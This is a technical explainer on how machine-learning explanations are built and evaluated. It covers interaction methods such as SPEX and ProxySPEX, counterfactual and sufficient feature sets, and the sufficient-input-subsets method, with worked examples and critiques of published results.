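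However, m can be huge. An AND of ten features is a single term, but an OR of ten features expands into 1,023 terms. For two features, OR is x1 + x2 − x1x2. Describing redundant evidence this way therefore takes many terms.

Sum-of-Parts, the model that You and colleagues built, uses at most 20 groups. For each input, a trained module selects the groups, each containing 20% of the features. An existing network with frozen weights makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second trained module sets the weight of each prediction. The model's output is the weighted sum of these predictions, so the contributions shown to a reader always add up to the output. Removing a group may not simply subtract its contribution, however, because the modules may select different groups and weights for the altered input. The theorem shows only that suitable groups exist, and training may not find them.

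On photographs from ImageNet-S, Sum-of-Parts did better than every baseline on both insertion and deletion. The deletion column gives the average remaining score, so lower is better.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.930 | 0.109 | 26.7% |
| SHAP | 0.878 | 0.421 | 30.6% |
| LIME | 0.859 | 0.476 | 32.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.661 | 0.664 | 58.1% |

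These numbers are limited evidence for Sum-of-Parts. To make the attribution methods comparable, You and colleagues turned each one into a model that receives only its top 20% of features. Every row therefore describes a different model, so Edin and colleagues' warning about comparing raw scores between models applies. On the other tasks, some baselines had better deletion scores than Sum-of-Parts. You and colleagues respond that deletion favours models that use few features, which is reasonable but also weakens the deletion result where Sum-of-Parts scored best. The original network's error was 9.7%, so building in the explanation made the model much less accurate.

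One check does support the Sum-of-Parts groups, because it suggests that their shapes don't leak the label. A network trained to guess the class from the positions of the selected patches did no better than chance with Sum-of-Parts, but it reached 13.4% accuracy with one of the gradient-based baselines.

### How SPEX finds a few large interactions

SPEX leaves the model unchanged and searches up to about a thousand features for the sets that matter. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

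The method describes the model's output with a Fourier transform. Write m for a mask that says which features remain. Any function of the mask can be written as

f(m) = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of features in K that remain),

where the sum runs over every set K. Each term adds F(K) if an even number of K's features remain and subtracts it if the number is odd. For a two-feature AND, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each feature and ¼ for the pair. Simple formulas convert them into the indices above. Multiplying a single-feature coefficient by −2 gives the Shapley value of ½, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the Faith-Shap score of 1. (Larger inputs need longer sums.)

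SPEX assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets. It starts with 256 masks that follow an algebraic pattern. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs then sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the sum of each bin. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one of them.

SPEX then works out which set of features that coefficient belongs to by repeating the 256 runs with shifted masks. Each shift switches a fixed selection of features from present to absent or the reverse. If a bin contains only the coefficient for features 3 and 7, a shift that switches just one of them reverses the sign of the bin's total, and a shift that switches both leaves it unchanged. For an input of about 100 features, the signs from 40 shifts are enough to identify the set.

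Some signs will be wrong because small coefficients share the bin. SPEX therefore takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. In the basic version, the decoder always recovers the set if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the set is at most five. SPEX runs the whole procedure with three different mask patterns. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins in all three, which may leave another bin with only one large coefficient. It repeats this until it finds no new coefficients.

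An input with 93 to 215 features takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls, and one with 974 to 1,992 features takes 43,008. Testing every pair or triple separately would take far more, since a thousand features have 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples.

### Do the fitted functions predict removals?

*SPEX* measures faithfulness by how well the fitted function predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with the best single-feature method and, where enumeration was feasible, with the best index that enumerates every set of features up to some size.

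| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best enumerating index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting | 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | not feasible |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |
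| Questions needing several facts | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Questions needing several facts | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Interactions clearly help, though the gain ranges from 0.04 to 0.49. Where enumeration is feasible, it does about as well as SPEX, and sometimes slightly better. The enumerating index in the table is Faith-Banzhaf, which is Faith-Shap with equal weights for all subsets, matching the random masks in the test. On the shortest questions in the last task, Faith-Shap had an R² of −19 when limited to pairs and 0.73 when it could use sets of four. Its weights favour nearly full and nearly empty inputs, while a random mask hides about half the features. Errors in estimating the scores probably made the fit worse.

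This also weakens R² as a test. With 100 features, a random mask will almost never keep 95 of them, so a high R² doesn't show that the function predicts what happens when a few features are removed from the complete input.

A second experiment tests that question more directly. The evaluator uses the fitted function to predict which r features would change the output most if removed together, then removes them from the real input. On long inputs, removing the features selected with SPEX changed the output more than removing those selected with single-feature methods. On inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX beat the pairwise indices on both question-answering tasks and roughly matched them on film reviews.

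A smaller example tests an explanation by deleting a whole sentence. In an altered trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The problem's last sentence says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched", which should make the correct answer more obvious. SHAP gave positive scores to many of the words around "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that those words helped. SPEX gave many words in the sentence negative scores and found a large interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

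### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by exploiting nesting, the tendency Butler and colleagues found for strong interactions to contain smaller strong ones. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the outputs from the masks.
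3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Refit those coefficients to the original outputs if that improves the predictions.

Trees suit nested interactions because they split on one feature at a time. If "never" has some effect by itself, a tree is likely to split on it early, and later splits can then capture how the effect of "fails" differs between the two sides. The third step needs no further calls to the language model, because the coefficients of a tree follow from its splits by simple arithmetic.

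For 100 features, the experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 calls. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold with a small language model and fivefold with a larger image–text model, because training the trees also takes time. In the removal test, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a linear fit. With the same number of calls, SPEX beat the linear fit only on film reviews.

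The shortcut fails when interactions aren't nested. Butler and colleagues built functions from ten random sets of five features, with no effects from any smaller sets, and the trees predicted them poorly. No single split improves the predictions in such a function, so the tree-fitting procedure has no basis for choosing the first one. SPEX doesn't need nesting, so it is the safer choice if a model might contain isolated interactions and the extra calls are feasible.

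### Removing attention heads

The removed parts can also be components of the model rather than the input. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, which move information between words. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and studied three layers (96 heads) at a time. They removed a head by setting its output to zero and scaling up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate.

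In this experiment, the researchers scored the model by its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group of layers, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random selections of heads, which took about two and a half hours. They then fitted a linear function and ProxySPEX to the results, used each to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX's selections gave higher accuracy than the linear function's at every level of removal in the early, middle and late layers, and higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random selections.

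This is good evidence about joint removal because the combinations were chosen using the fitted functions and tested on new questions. But the test covered only one model and one subject, and each question changes the score by almost a percentage point. Interactions accounted for more of the fitted function in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer, so scoring heads one at a time is riskier there.

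### Reading and checking the scores

Explanations that name groups of features don't always do better on removal tests. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, single tokens led on comprehensiveness more often than token pairs did, and phrase pairs never led. This may be partly because some pairs matter only when both tokens are present. Removing one token already eliminates the pair's effect, so removing the other uses up one of the allowed removals and changes nothing further. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this in their removal tests by searching for the set of features with the largest predicted joint effect, which may not be the highest-scoring interaction.

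Nobody knows the true interactions in real text, so reported ones are hard to check. *SPEX* takes its ten strongest interactions, calculates the share of sentences in each that people marked as evidence, and averages those shares. A single marked sentence gets full credit, and so does a pair of marked sentences whose interaction has the wrong sign. The measure therefore shows whether a method finds the right sentences, but not whether it correctly identifies how they combine.

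Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, make a similar criticism. They grade interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence and give SPEX partial credit on three. It gets no credit for a stable reading that different users would share, or for prospective experiments. They say researchers still find complex interactions between words or phrases difficult to interpret, and that the human annotations are a flat list, which doesn't match the structure of SPEX's output. The grades come from brief demonstrations, but Yu co-wrote both SPEX and ProxySPEX, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostile.

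For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept an average of 370 coefficients, far more than anyone could use to understand one sentence. For the longest reviews it kept about 82. A figure in a paper usually shows only the top few interactions, but the reported R² is for the whole function. Butler and colleagues found that R² rose steadily as they kept more coefficients, so the few interactions shown are less faithful than the reported score suggests.

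## Counterfactual combinations and necessary or sufficient sets

A person whose loan application was rejected mostly wants to know what would get it approved. A change in the model's score matters to them only if it moves the score across the lender's threshold. To address this, an explanation can sort sets of features by how they affect the decision.

A flipping set is a set of features that, when removed or altered together, change the decision. A sufficient set is a set of features that preserve the decision when all other features are removed. Either kind is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same property. A counterfactual explanation names a flipping set, usually with the new values that change the decision, as in "the bank would have approved you with an income of $40,000".

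Removing a feature and changing it to a chosen value can give different results. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe two reviews that differ only in the last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. A model labels the first positive and the second negative. Deleting the last word makes the reviews identical, so it can flip only one of the two labels. Swapping "good" and "bad" flips both, which shows that both labels depend on the last word.

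### A rule with two ways to flip

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that outputs yes if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5. All three features start at 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0.

| Removed | Kept | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a, b, c | 0.6 | yes |
| a | b, c | 0.2 | no |
| b | a, c | 0.5 | yes |
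| c | a, b | 0.5 | yes |
| a, b | c | 0.1 | no |
| a, c | b | 0.1 | no |
| b, c | a | 0.4 | no |
| a, b, c | nothing | 0 | no |

The minimal flipping sets are {a} and {b, c}. The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, because a reaches 0.5 only with b or c.

An evaluator who sees only the decision and removes one feature at a time would conclude that b and c are irrelevant. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, removing either feature alone gives a drop of 0, but removing both gives a drop of 1. They are therefore a redundant pair with an interaction of −1. The total is additive, so the threshold alone creates this interaction. Someone who could see the total and knew the threshold could work out all eight decisions from the drops in the total when each of the three features is removed alone.

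A ranking of the features can't express this result either, because its top one, two and three features form nested sets. A ranking has to put a last to return {b, c} and first to return {a}, so it can't return both. If a is something the applicant can't change, such as their age, {b, c} is the only useful answer, and a ranking that starts with a will never return it.

Mothilal and colleagues describe the rule using the theory of actual causality, which has a weaker and a stricter standard for what counts as a cause. Under the weaker standard, all three features caused the yes, because changing each one flips the decision for some setting of the others (changing b does when c is 0). Under the stricter standard, a single feature counts only if changing it alone flips the decision, so only a qualifies. Applying either standard to one feature at a time doesn't show that changing b and c together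 can flip the decision.

### How the two kinds of set are related

Each minimal flipping set in the example shares a feature with each minimal sufficient set. The flipping set {a} shares a with both sufficient sets, while {b, c} shares b with {a, b} and c with {a, c}. A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares a member with every set in it.

This overlap always occurs if adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Removing a set S is the same operation as keeping only the features outside S, so removing S flips the decision exactly when the features outside it aren't sufficient. If a flipping set shared no features with some sufficient set, removing it would leave that whole sufficient set in place, and the decision wouldn't change. So every flipping set must overlap every sufficient set. Conversely, a set that overlaps every minimal sufficient set leaves none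 of them intact, so removing it flips the decision. The minimal flipping sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and the same argument shows that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues established this duality for machine-learning models, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. Their theorem covers models that can be represented by a finite set of logical sentences, and they suggest dividing continuous features into intervals. The theorem also relies on definitions that cover every value a feature could take, instead of one stand-in value.

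Given a complete list of one kind of set, we can use the duality to calculate the other kind without running the model again. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the related result that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. So a feature like b that matters for keeping a decision also matters for changing it.

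The lists can be very long, though. Suppose a model outputs yes when at least 11 of 20 features are present, and all 20 are. Any 11 features form a minimal sufficient set, which gives 167,960 such sets, and any 10 form a minimal flipping set, which gives 184,756. Even with a complete list, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can still find it in practice.

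### When two flips cancel

Combinations are easy to predict if removing features can only lower the score. Once removing a set of features has pushed the score below the threshold, removing more can't raise it again, so removing any larger set that contains the first also flips the decision.

One feature that counts against the decision is enough to break this. Add a feature d, also equal to 1, with a weight of −0.1:

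yes if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c − 0.1d is at least 0.5.

The total is now exactly 0.5. Removing b lowers it to 0.4 and flips the decision, but removing b and d together leaves it at 0.5. The minimal flipping sets are {a}, {b} and {c}, and the minimal sufficient sets are still {a, b} and {a, c}. The duality fails too, because {b} and {a, c} share no features.

Removing two *minimal* flipping sets together still flips the decision here. Removing any member of a minimal flipping set must lower the total, because otherwise the set would flip the decision without that member. Removing the members of the second set as well can therefore only lower the total further. This argument works for any additive score with a threshold. It also works when features are changed to chosen values instead of removed, provided the two counterfactuals don't give the same feature different values.

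When features interact, two valid counterfactuals can cancel each other, as the two single removals do in XOR. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives an example in which a model decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema.

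| Weather | Friend likes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| mild | climbing | mountain |
| freezing | climbing | cinema |
| mild | skiing | cinema |
| freezing | skiing | mountain |

Starting from the top row, changing "mild" to "freezing" is a correct counterfactual, and so is changing "climbing" to "skiing". But making both changes leads back to the mountain. Each counterfactual is correct only if everything else stays the same.

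### Definitions that cover every value

Logic-based methods avoid part of this problem by not using a stand-in value. They define the two kinds of set like this:

- S is sufficient if every possible input that matches the original on S gets the same decision.
- S is flipping if at least one possible input that matches the original everywhere outside S gets a different decision.

These definitions are monotone. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves fewer inputs to check, so the set stays sufficient. Adding a feature to a flipping set keeps it a flipping set, because the added feature can keep its old value. In the rule with four features, each of which can be 0 or 1, {b, d} is again a flipping set because changing b alone is allowed. The only minimal sufficient set is now {a, b, c}. Fixing only a and b is no longer enough, because the total is 0.4 when c is 0 and d is 1. The minimal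 flipping sets {a}, {b} and {c} each share a feature with {a, b, c}, so the duality holds again.

Monotonicity also means that finding a minimal set takes much less computation. An algorithm can start with all features and try dropping each one once, which takes one check per feature instead of a search through every subset. But each check has to cover all possible inputs of the relevant kind, so it requires formal reasoning about the model instead of a single run.

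The values a feature is allowed to take can change which sets are flipping or sufficient. In the three-feature rule, removing b has no effect on the decision. If b could also take the value −1, that change would lower the total to 0.4, and {b} would be a flipping set. A sufficient set must also guarantee the decision for combinations of values that no real applicant has, which can make it larger than a reader would expect. Some researchers add constraints to rule out such combinations.

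A more serious weakness is that a flipping set of this kind guarantees only that *some* change to its features will flip the prediction. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), the features can take "some arbitrary value" from their domain. Amgoud and Cooper object that a set without the new values is useless to the person who receives it, at least when features have more than two possible values.

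*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) fills this gap with explanations that give the features to change, their new values, and the other features that must stay as they are to guarantee that the output flips. All remaining features can vary. In the paper's example, a model outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. One explanation is to change feature 2 to 1 while keeping feature 1 at 1, whatever the value of feature 3. Another is to change feature 3 to 1, whatever the values of features 1 and 2.

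With this extra list, a reader can tell whether two counterfactuals are safe to combine. In the model above, changing feature 3 works regardless of the other features, so also changing feature 2 does no harm. In the friend example, changing the weather to "freezing" works only if she still likes climbing, and changing her activity to "skiing" works only if the weather stays mild. Each change breaks the condition for the other, so a reader would know not to rely on making both changes.

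Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features, using tree ensembles and small neural networks.

| Model | Features changed (mean / median) | Features that must stay fixed (mean / median) | Seconds per explanation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 2.0 / 1 | 8.2 / 7 | 2.1 |
| Neural networks | 2.1 / 1 | 20.6 / 17 | 0.3 |

The datasets had 27 features on average, so the guarantee for the neural networks probably left only a few features free to vary. If so, it gives little more information than an ordinary counterfactual. The networks also had at most 1,121 trained parameters, so the results don't show that the method would work on a large model.

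In the same experiments, predictions made by the tree ensembles often had many different counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed as few features as possible, counting different ranges of new values separately. The median was 19 per prediction and the maximum was 17,697, excluding 428 predictions for which the search hadn't finished after five minutes.

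### Do the top-ranked features flip the decision?

Attributions are much more common than formally verified sets, so it's useful to know whether their top-ranked features are flipping or sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving counterfactual search methods a restricted choice of features. For each test they asked for between one and eight different counterfactuals, and used two measures:

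- **Necessity** is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the search finds when it can change only the feature in question.
- **Sufficiency** is the share it finds when it can change everything, minus the share it finds when that feature has to stay fixed.

High necessity means that changing the feature often flips the decision. High sufficiency means that the decision is hard to flip without changing it.

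One study used 200 test cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8 features) and German-Credit (20 features). It examined the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest for each case. On German-Credit, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, while changing the features outside the top three changed the prediction almost 100% of the time. The pattern was similar but weaker on Adult-Income.

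LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it. The company gives each loan a grade, which combines several risk factors, and LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always flipped the decision when the researchers asked for one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly as they asked for more.

Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit because the search could flip nearly every decision without changing the feature being tested. Even on LendingClub, the top feature's sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE, a method that searches for several different counterfactuals. A simpler search method sometimes gave higher sufficiency there, but only because it had trouble finding several different counterfactuals.

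Mothilal and colleagues then repeated the tests on sets of the top one, two or three features. Necessity rose, as expected, but stayed below 100% whenever they asked for more than one counterfactual. Sufficiency didn't improve, so even with all three top-ranked features fixed, changing the other features could still flip the decisions.

They also studied a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. DiCE found one counterfactual for every case, whether or not a top-three feature had to stay fixed. When asked for eight, it found 68% of them either way, so sufficiency was again about zero. LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the severity rating a nurse assigns on arrival.

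From these results, Mothilal and colleagues suggest that top-ranked features become less necessary and less sufficient as the number of features grows. This is plausible because, with 222 features, there are many ways to change a prediction while keeping any three of them fixed, and the margin that one feature has to overcome may depend on dozens of others. But the evidence comes from four datasets that also differ in subject, model and feature types.

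The measures put short lists at a disadvantage. The German-Credit test compares one feature with the 17 outside the top three, and changing 17 features should flip a decision much more easily, however good the ranking is. A comparison with random single features would have been fairer. Requiring several *different* counterfactuals also limits the score. A feature with two possible values can supply only one, so its necessity can't exceed 12.5% when the test requires eight. And in the rule with a, b and c, even the dominant feature isn't sufficient alone. The results show that a short list from LIME or SHAP usually doesn't control the decision, but not that another list of the same length would have done better.

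The later experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that another single feature often could flip the decision. The median number of changed features was one, so a single feature was enough for at least half of their predictions. Their datasets and models were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier numbers, but it is consistent with an attribution ranking a decisive feature lower down. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were first and second by that count in 98% of cases, while LIME ranked them 13th and 18th.

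Attributions and counterfactuals don't have to disagree this much. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley-based attributions are equivalent to counting how often each feature changes in them. The gap in the earlier study therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the methods. For example, they ran SHAP with each feature's median as its stand-in value, and acknowledged that this could have limited SHAP.

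### Using counterfactuals to score explanations

Ge and colleagues turn the same idea into a faithfulness score. Given the features that an explanation names, they search for new values of those features that flip the decision, and compute

score = share of inputs whose decision flips / average distance between original and altered inputs.

A high score means that small changes to the named features are enough to change the prediction. This avoids the problem with "good" and "bad", because the search can replace the word instead of deleting it.

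Ge and colleagues tested the counterfactual score on logistic regression, a simple model whose important features they could read from its weights. They ranked six explanation methods by how many of those features each one recovered, then compared this ranking with the rankings from different faithfulness scores. On the Adult dataset, the counterfactual score ranked all six methods correctly. Comprehensiveness had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the correct ranking, and the share of decisions flipped by removal had a correlation of 0.47. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.87 for the counterfactual score and 0.73 for comprehensiveness.

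In the film reviews, a flipped decision was weak evidence that the explanation had found an important word. Words are hard to search through one by one, so the search adjusted the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and the result needn't correspond to any real word. This gave the search so much freedom that changing randomly chosen words flipped 87% of the decisions, whereas removing them flipped 8%. Most of the useful information came from the distance, which was about twice as large for random words as for the words that the model's own weights identified.

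Only one experiment tested explanations with two features, and it compared four methods. The counterfactual score again ranked the methods correctly, while comprehensiveness, the sufficiency gap and the flip rate all swapped the top two. With only four methods, that one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. The test model also adds up the contributions of its features before converting the total to a probability, so counterfactual combinations can't cancel in it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how the score performs when features interact.

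### What an explainer can guarantee

Amgoud and Cooper start with nine properties that one might want from a counterfactual explainer and work out which are compatible. They identify seven combinations of these properties that no explainer can satisfy.

Some of these conflicts follow directly from how the properties are worded. One property requires an explanation to contain only values the input already has, and another requires it to contain only new values, so only an empty explanation satisfies both. This isn't much of a limitation, because the two properties describe different kinds of explanation.

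Other conflicts matter more in practice. If an explainer names only current values and guarantees that any replacement of them changes the decision, it will sometimes have no answer to return. In the friend example, freezing weather and a friend who likes reading lead to the cinema. The decision stays the same if "freezing" becomes "mild", if "reading" becomes "climbing", or if the two values become "mild" and "skiing". No set of current values meets the guarantee, so the explainer must return nothing. A similar conflict arises for explanations made of new values that must change the decision whatever the rest of the input contains.

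The compatible properties lead to five families of explainer. The table gives each family's shortest explanations for the case where the weather is mild, the friend likes climbing, and the decision is the mountain. "Sufficient" here means enough to *change* the decision, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in "sufficient set".

| Family | What an explanation names | Always exists? | Shortest examples |
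|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values shared by every input with this decision | no | none |
| Local necessary | current values whose replacement always changes the decision | no | "mild"; "climbing" |
| Global sufficient | values that never occur together in an input with this decision | yes | "hot"; "reading" |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, but only new values | no | "hot"; "reading" |
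| Credulous sufficient | new values that flip this input if the rest stays the same | yes | "hot"; "freezing"; "reading"; "skiing" |

The families differ in what happens when someone combines two explanations. No input with "hot" or "reading" leads to the mountain, so a person who makes either change can change the other feature too without undoing the flip. Changing to "freezing" or to "skiing" alone also flips the decision, but making both changes restores it. Even combining the local necessary explanations can undo the flip. Replacing "mild" or "climbing" alone always changes the decision, but replacing both can produce freezing weather and skiing, which leads to the mountain again.

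For a model written as a logical formula, Amgoud and Cooper show that checking a credulous explanation is quick. Checking a sceptical sufficient one, which gives the stronger guarantee, is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no fast general method. They also find that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers are credulous. Anyone who plans to act on two counterfactuals from such an explainer should therefore run the model on the combined changes first, which takes only one more call.

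## Which explainers can give more than one usable explanation

If an explanation lists income, debt and credit history, the three features could be one set that only works together, or three separate reasons that would each have been enough. A single list doesn't distinguish these cases, so an explainer has to return several sets to give several explanations.

Extra sets are only useful if they hold up. A usable explanation passes four tests:

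- **Valid for this prediction.** Keeping the named features preserves the decision, or changing them flips it, depending on what the explanation claims.
- **Minimal.** No feature in the set is there for nothing.
- **Distinct from the others.** Two minimal sets always differ by at least one feature each, but a user may want less overlap than that.
- **Not an artefact of removal.** The features support the decision in the complete input, and don't just appear to because removing the other features changed their role.

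### Two beer reviews

Camburu and colleagues have a toy model, useful for trying out these tests, that scores how much a reviewer liked a beer's taste. The model assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect word ("tastes", "smell" or "appearance"), and removed words leave a blank that still counts towards distance. "Good" and "refreshing" each score 0.6, and "amazing" scores 1. If several positive words go with the same aspect, the model uses the strongest one's score.

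The review "Tastes good, refreshing" gets 0.6.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "Tastes", "good", "refreshing" | 0.6 |
| "Tastes", "good" | 0.6 |
| "Tastes", "refreshing" | 0.6 |
| "good", "refreshing" | 0 |
| any one word | 0 |

{Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} both pass all four tests. Both need "Tastes" because an opinion word affects the model's output only when something connects it with taste.

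Another review reads "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Under the rules it scores 1. (The paper's figure prints 0.6, which looks like a misprint because the Shapley values beside it add up to 1.) "Tastes" and the first "amazing" are sufficient. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are also sufficient, and that set is minimal and distinct. But it fails the fourth test because the second "amazing" describes the smell, and only counts towards taste when "smell" is removed and "Tastes" becomes the nearest aspect word.

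Putting other words back is one way to catch this. Adding "smell" to "Tastes" and the second "amazing" lowers the score to 0, while no words added from the review can lower the score of "Tastes" and the first "amazing". The same thing happens with real image classifiers. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", the same label as the whole photo, but adding just 20 more pixels from the photo changes the label to "adolescent newt".

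Putting features back isn't a conclusive check, though. A third review describes "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", and a version of the model that adds up the three aspects gives it 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. "Amazing" and "appearance" score 1 by themselves, and adding "bad" and "taste" lowers that to 0.4. The score falls because the bad taste is real evidence against a high score, which "good smell" cancels in the full review, and not because the amazing appearance is an artefact. A fall is therefore a reason to look closer. A neural network has no rules to read, so the best available follow-up is probably to repeat the test with a different removal method.

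### Explainers that return one answer

LIME and SHAP each return one ranking. For "Tastes good, refreshing", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. The top word alone isn't sufficient, and the set of all three isn't minimal. The top two are "Tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing", depending on how the tie is broken. Both pairs are explanations, but because the top-k sets are nested, no choice of k gives both.

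Shapley values can still help with the fourth test. In the review with two "amazings", the first gets a Shapley value of 0.42 and the second only 0.08, so a user who has both the values and the sufficient sets would have good reason to distrust the second set.

L2X and INVASE train a separate network to select features, and return one subset per input. Camburu and colleagues point out that many explainers of this kind are designed to find only one subset. The subset they find may also not be valid. Selector–predictor models use one part to pick the features and another to predict from them, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives an example of one that doesn't always select a sufficient set.

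Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, returns a rule such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments". Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, describe an anchor as a box of inputs around the one being explained. Its precision is the probability that a random input from the box gets the same label. Unlike a test that keeps a few features and blanks the rest, this one lets the other features take whatever values they have in the data. It could expose the second "amazing", because many real reviews that mention taste and then call something else amazing won't praise the taste. But precision depends on which data the evaluator draws from, and the standard output is one anchor per input, even when another rule would be just as precise.

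### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, designed a method to return several sets. It is called sufficient input subsets, or SIS. The user picks a threshold τ that the model's score has to reach for the decision to count, and the method then works as follows:

1. **Remove backwards.** Starting from the full input, try removing each feature, and permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until nothing is left.
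2. **Rebuild.** Put features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. The features now present are one explanation.
3. **Repeat.** Set those features aside and run both steps again on the rest. Stop when the remaining features together score less than τ.

The removal step has to continue until the input is empty. For one image of a handwritten 9, the score falls below the threshold of 0.7, then rises back above it as more pixels are removed. Stopping when the score first fell below the threshold would have given a much larger set than necessary.

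For 100 features, one full sweep takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs of the model, and each further explanation needs another sweep over the remaining features. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a returned set takes that set's score below τ. This is slightly weaker than minimality, because if features interact, removing two together might still leave the score at or above τ. They also prove that removing all the returned sets from the input together takes its score below τ, unless the sets cover the entire input.

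With τ = 0.6 and the review "Tastes good, refreshing", removing "Tastes" would eliminate the whole score, while removing either "good" or "refreshing" would leave it unchanged. If the tie-break removes "refreshing", rebuilding gives {Tastes, good}, and the method sets both words aside. Only "refreshing" remains, which scores 0, so the search stops. It never finds {Tastes, refreshing} because "Tastes" is already taken. With the opposite tie-break, it would have returned {Tastes, refreshing} and missed {Tastes, good}.

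SIS can do worse on the review with two "amazings". At the start, removing "smell" doesn't lower the score, because the first "amazing" keeps it at 1. If the tie-break removes "smell" early, either "amazing" can pair with "Tastes", and another tie decides which one is kept. SIS may then return only the artefact, because the genuine explanation also needs "Tastes".

Carter and colleagues require that the sets share no features because this keeps the search feasible and the list short enough to read. The restriction does no harm when the evidence is separate. They show that the method recovers every group of features if the model takes the maximum over several groups that don't overlap and each group is enough on its own.

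### How often there is a second explanation

On beer reviews, where a neural network predicted the aroma rating, SIS found one or two sets for most reviews and three for one long review. On DNA sequences, where 422 networks predicted whether a particular protein would bind, it generally found only one set per sequence.

Image classifiers can show the same redundancy. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that for some images a small patch is enough to classify the object, yet removing that patch doesn't lower the model's confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for every small set of patches that was sufficient for a confident classification. It found about two per image if the sets couldn't share any patches, and about five if they could share one. This is the best available estimate of how many explanations the no-sharing rule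 excludes, and it suggests that SIS could miss more than half of the explanations on similar data.

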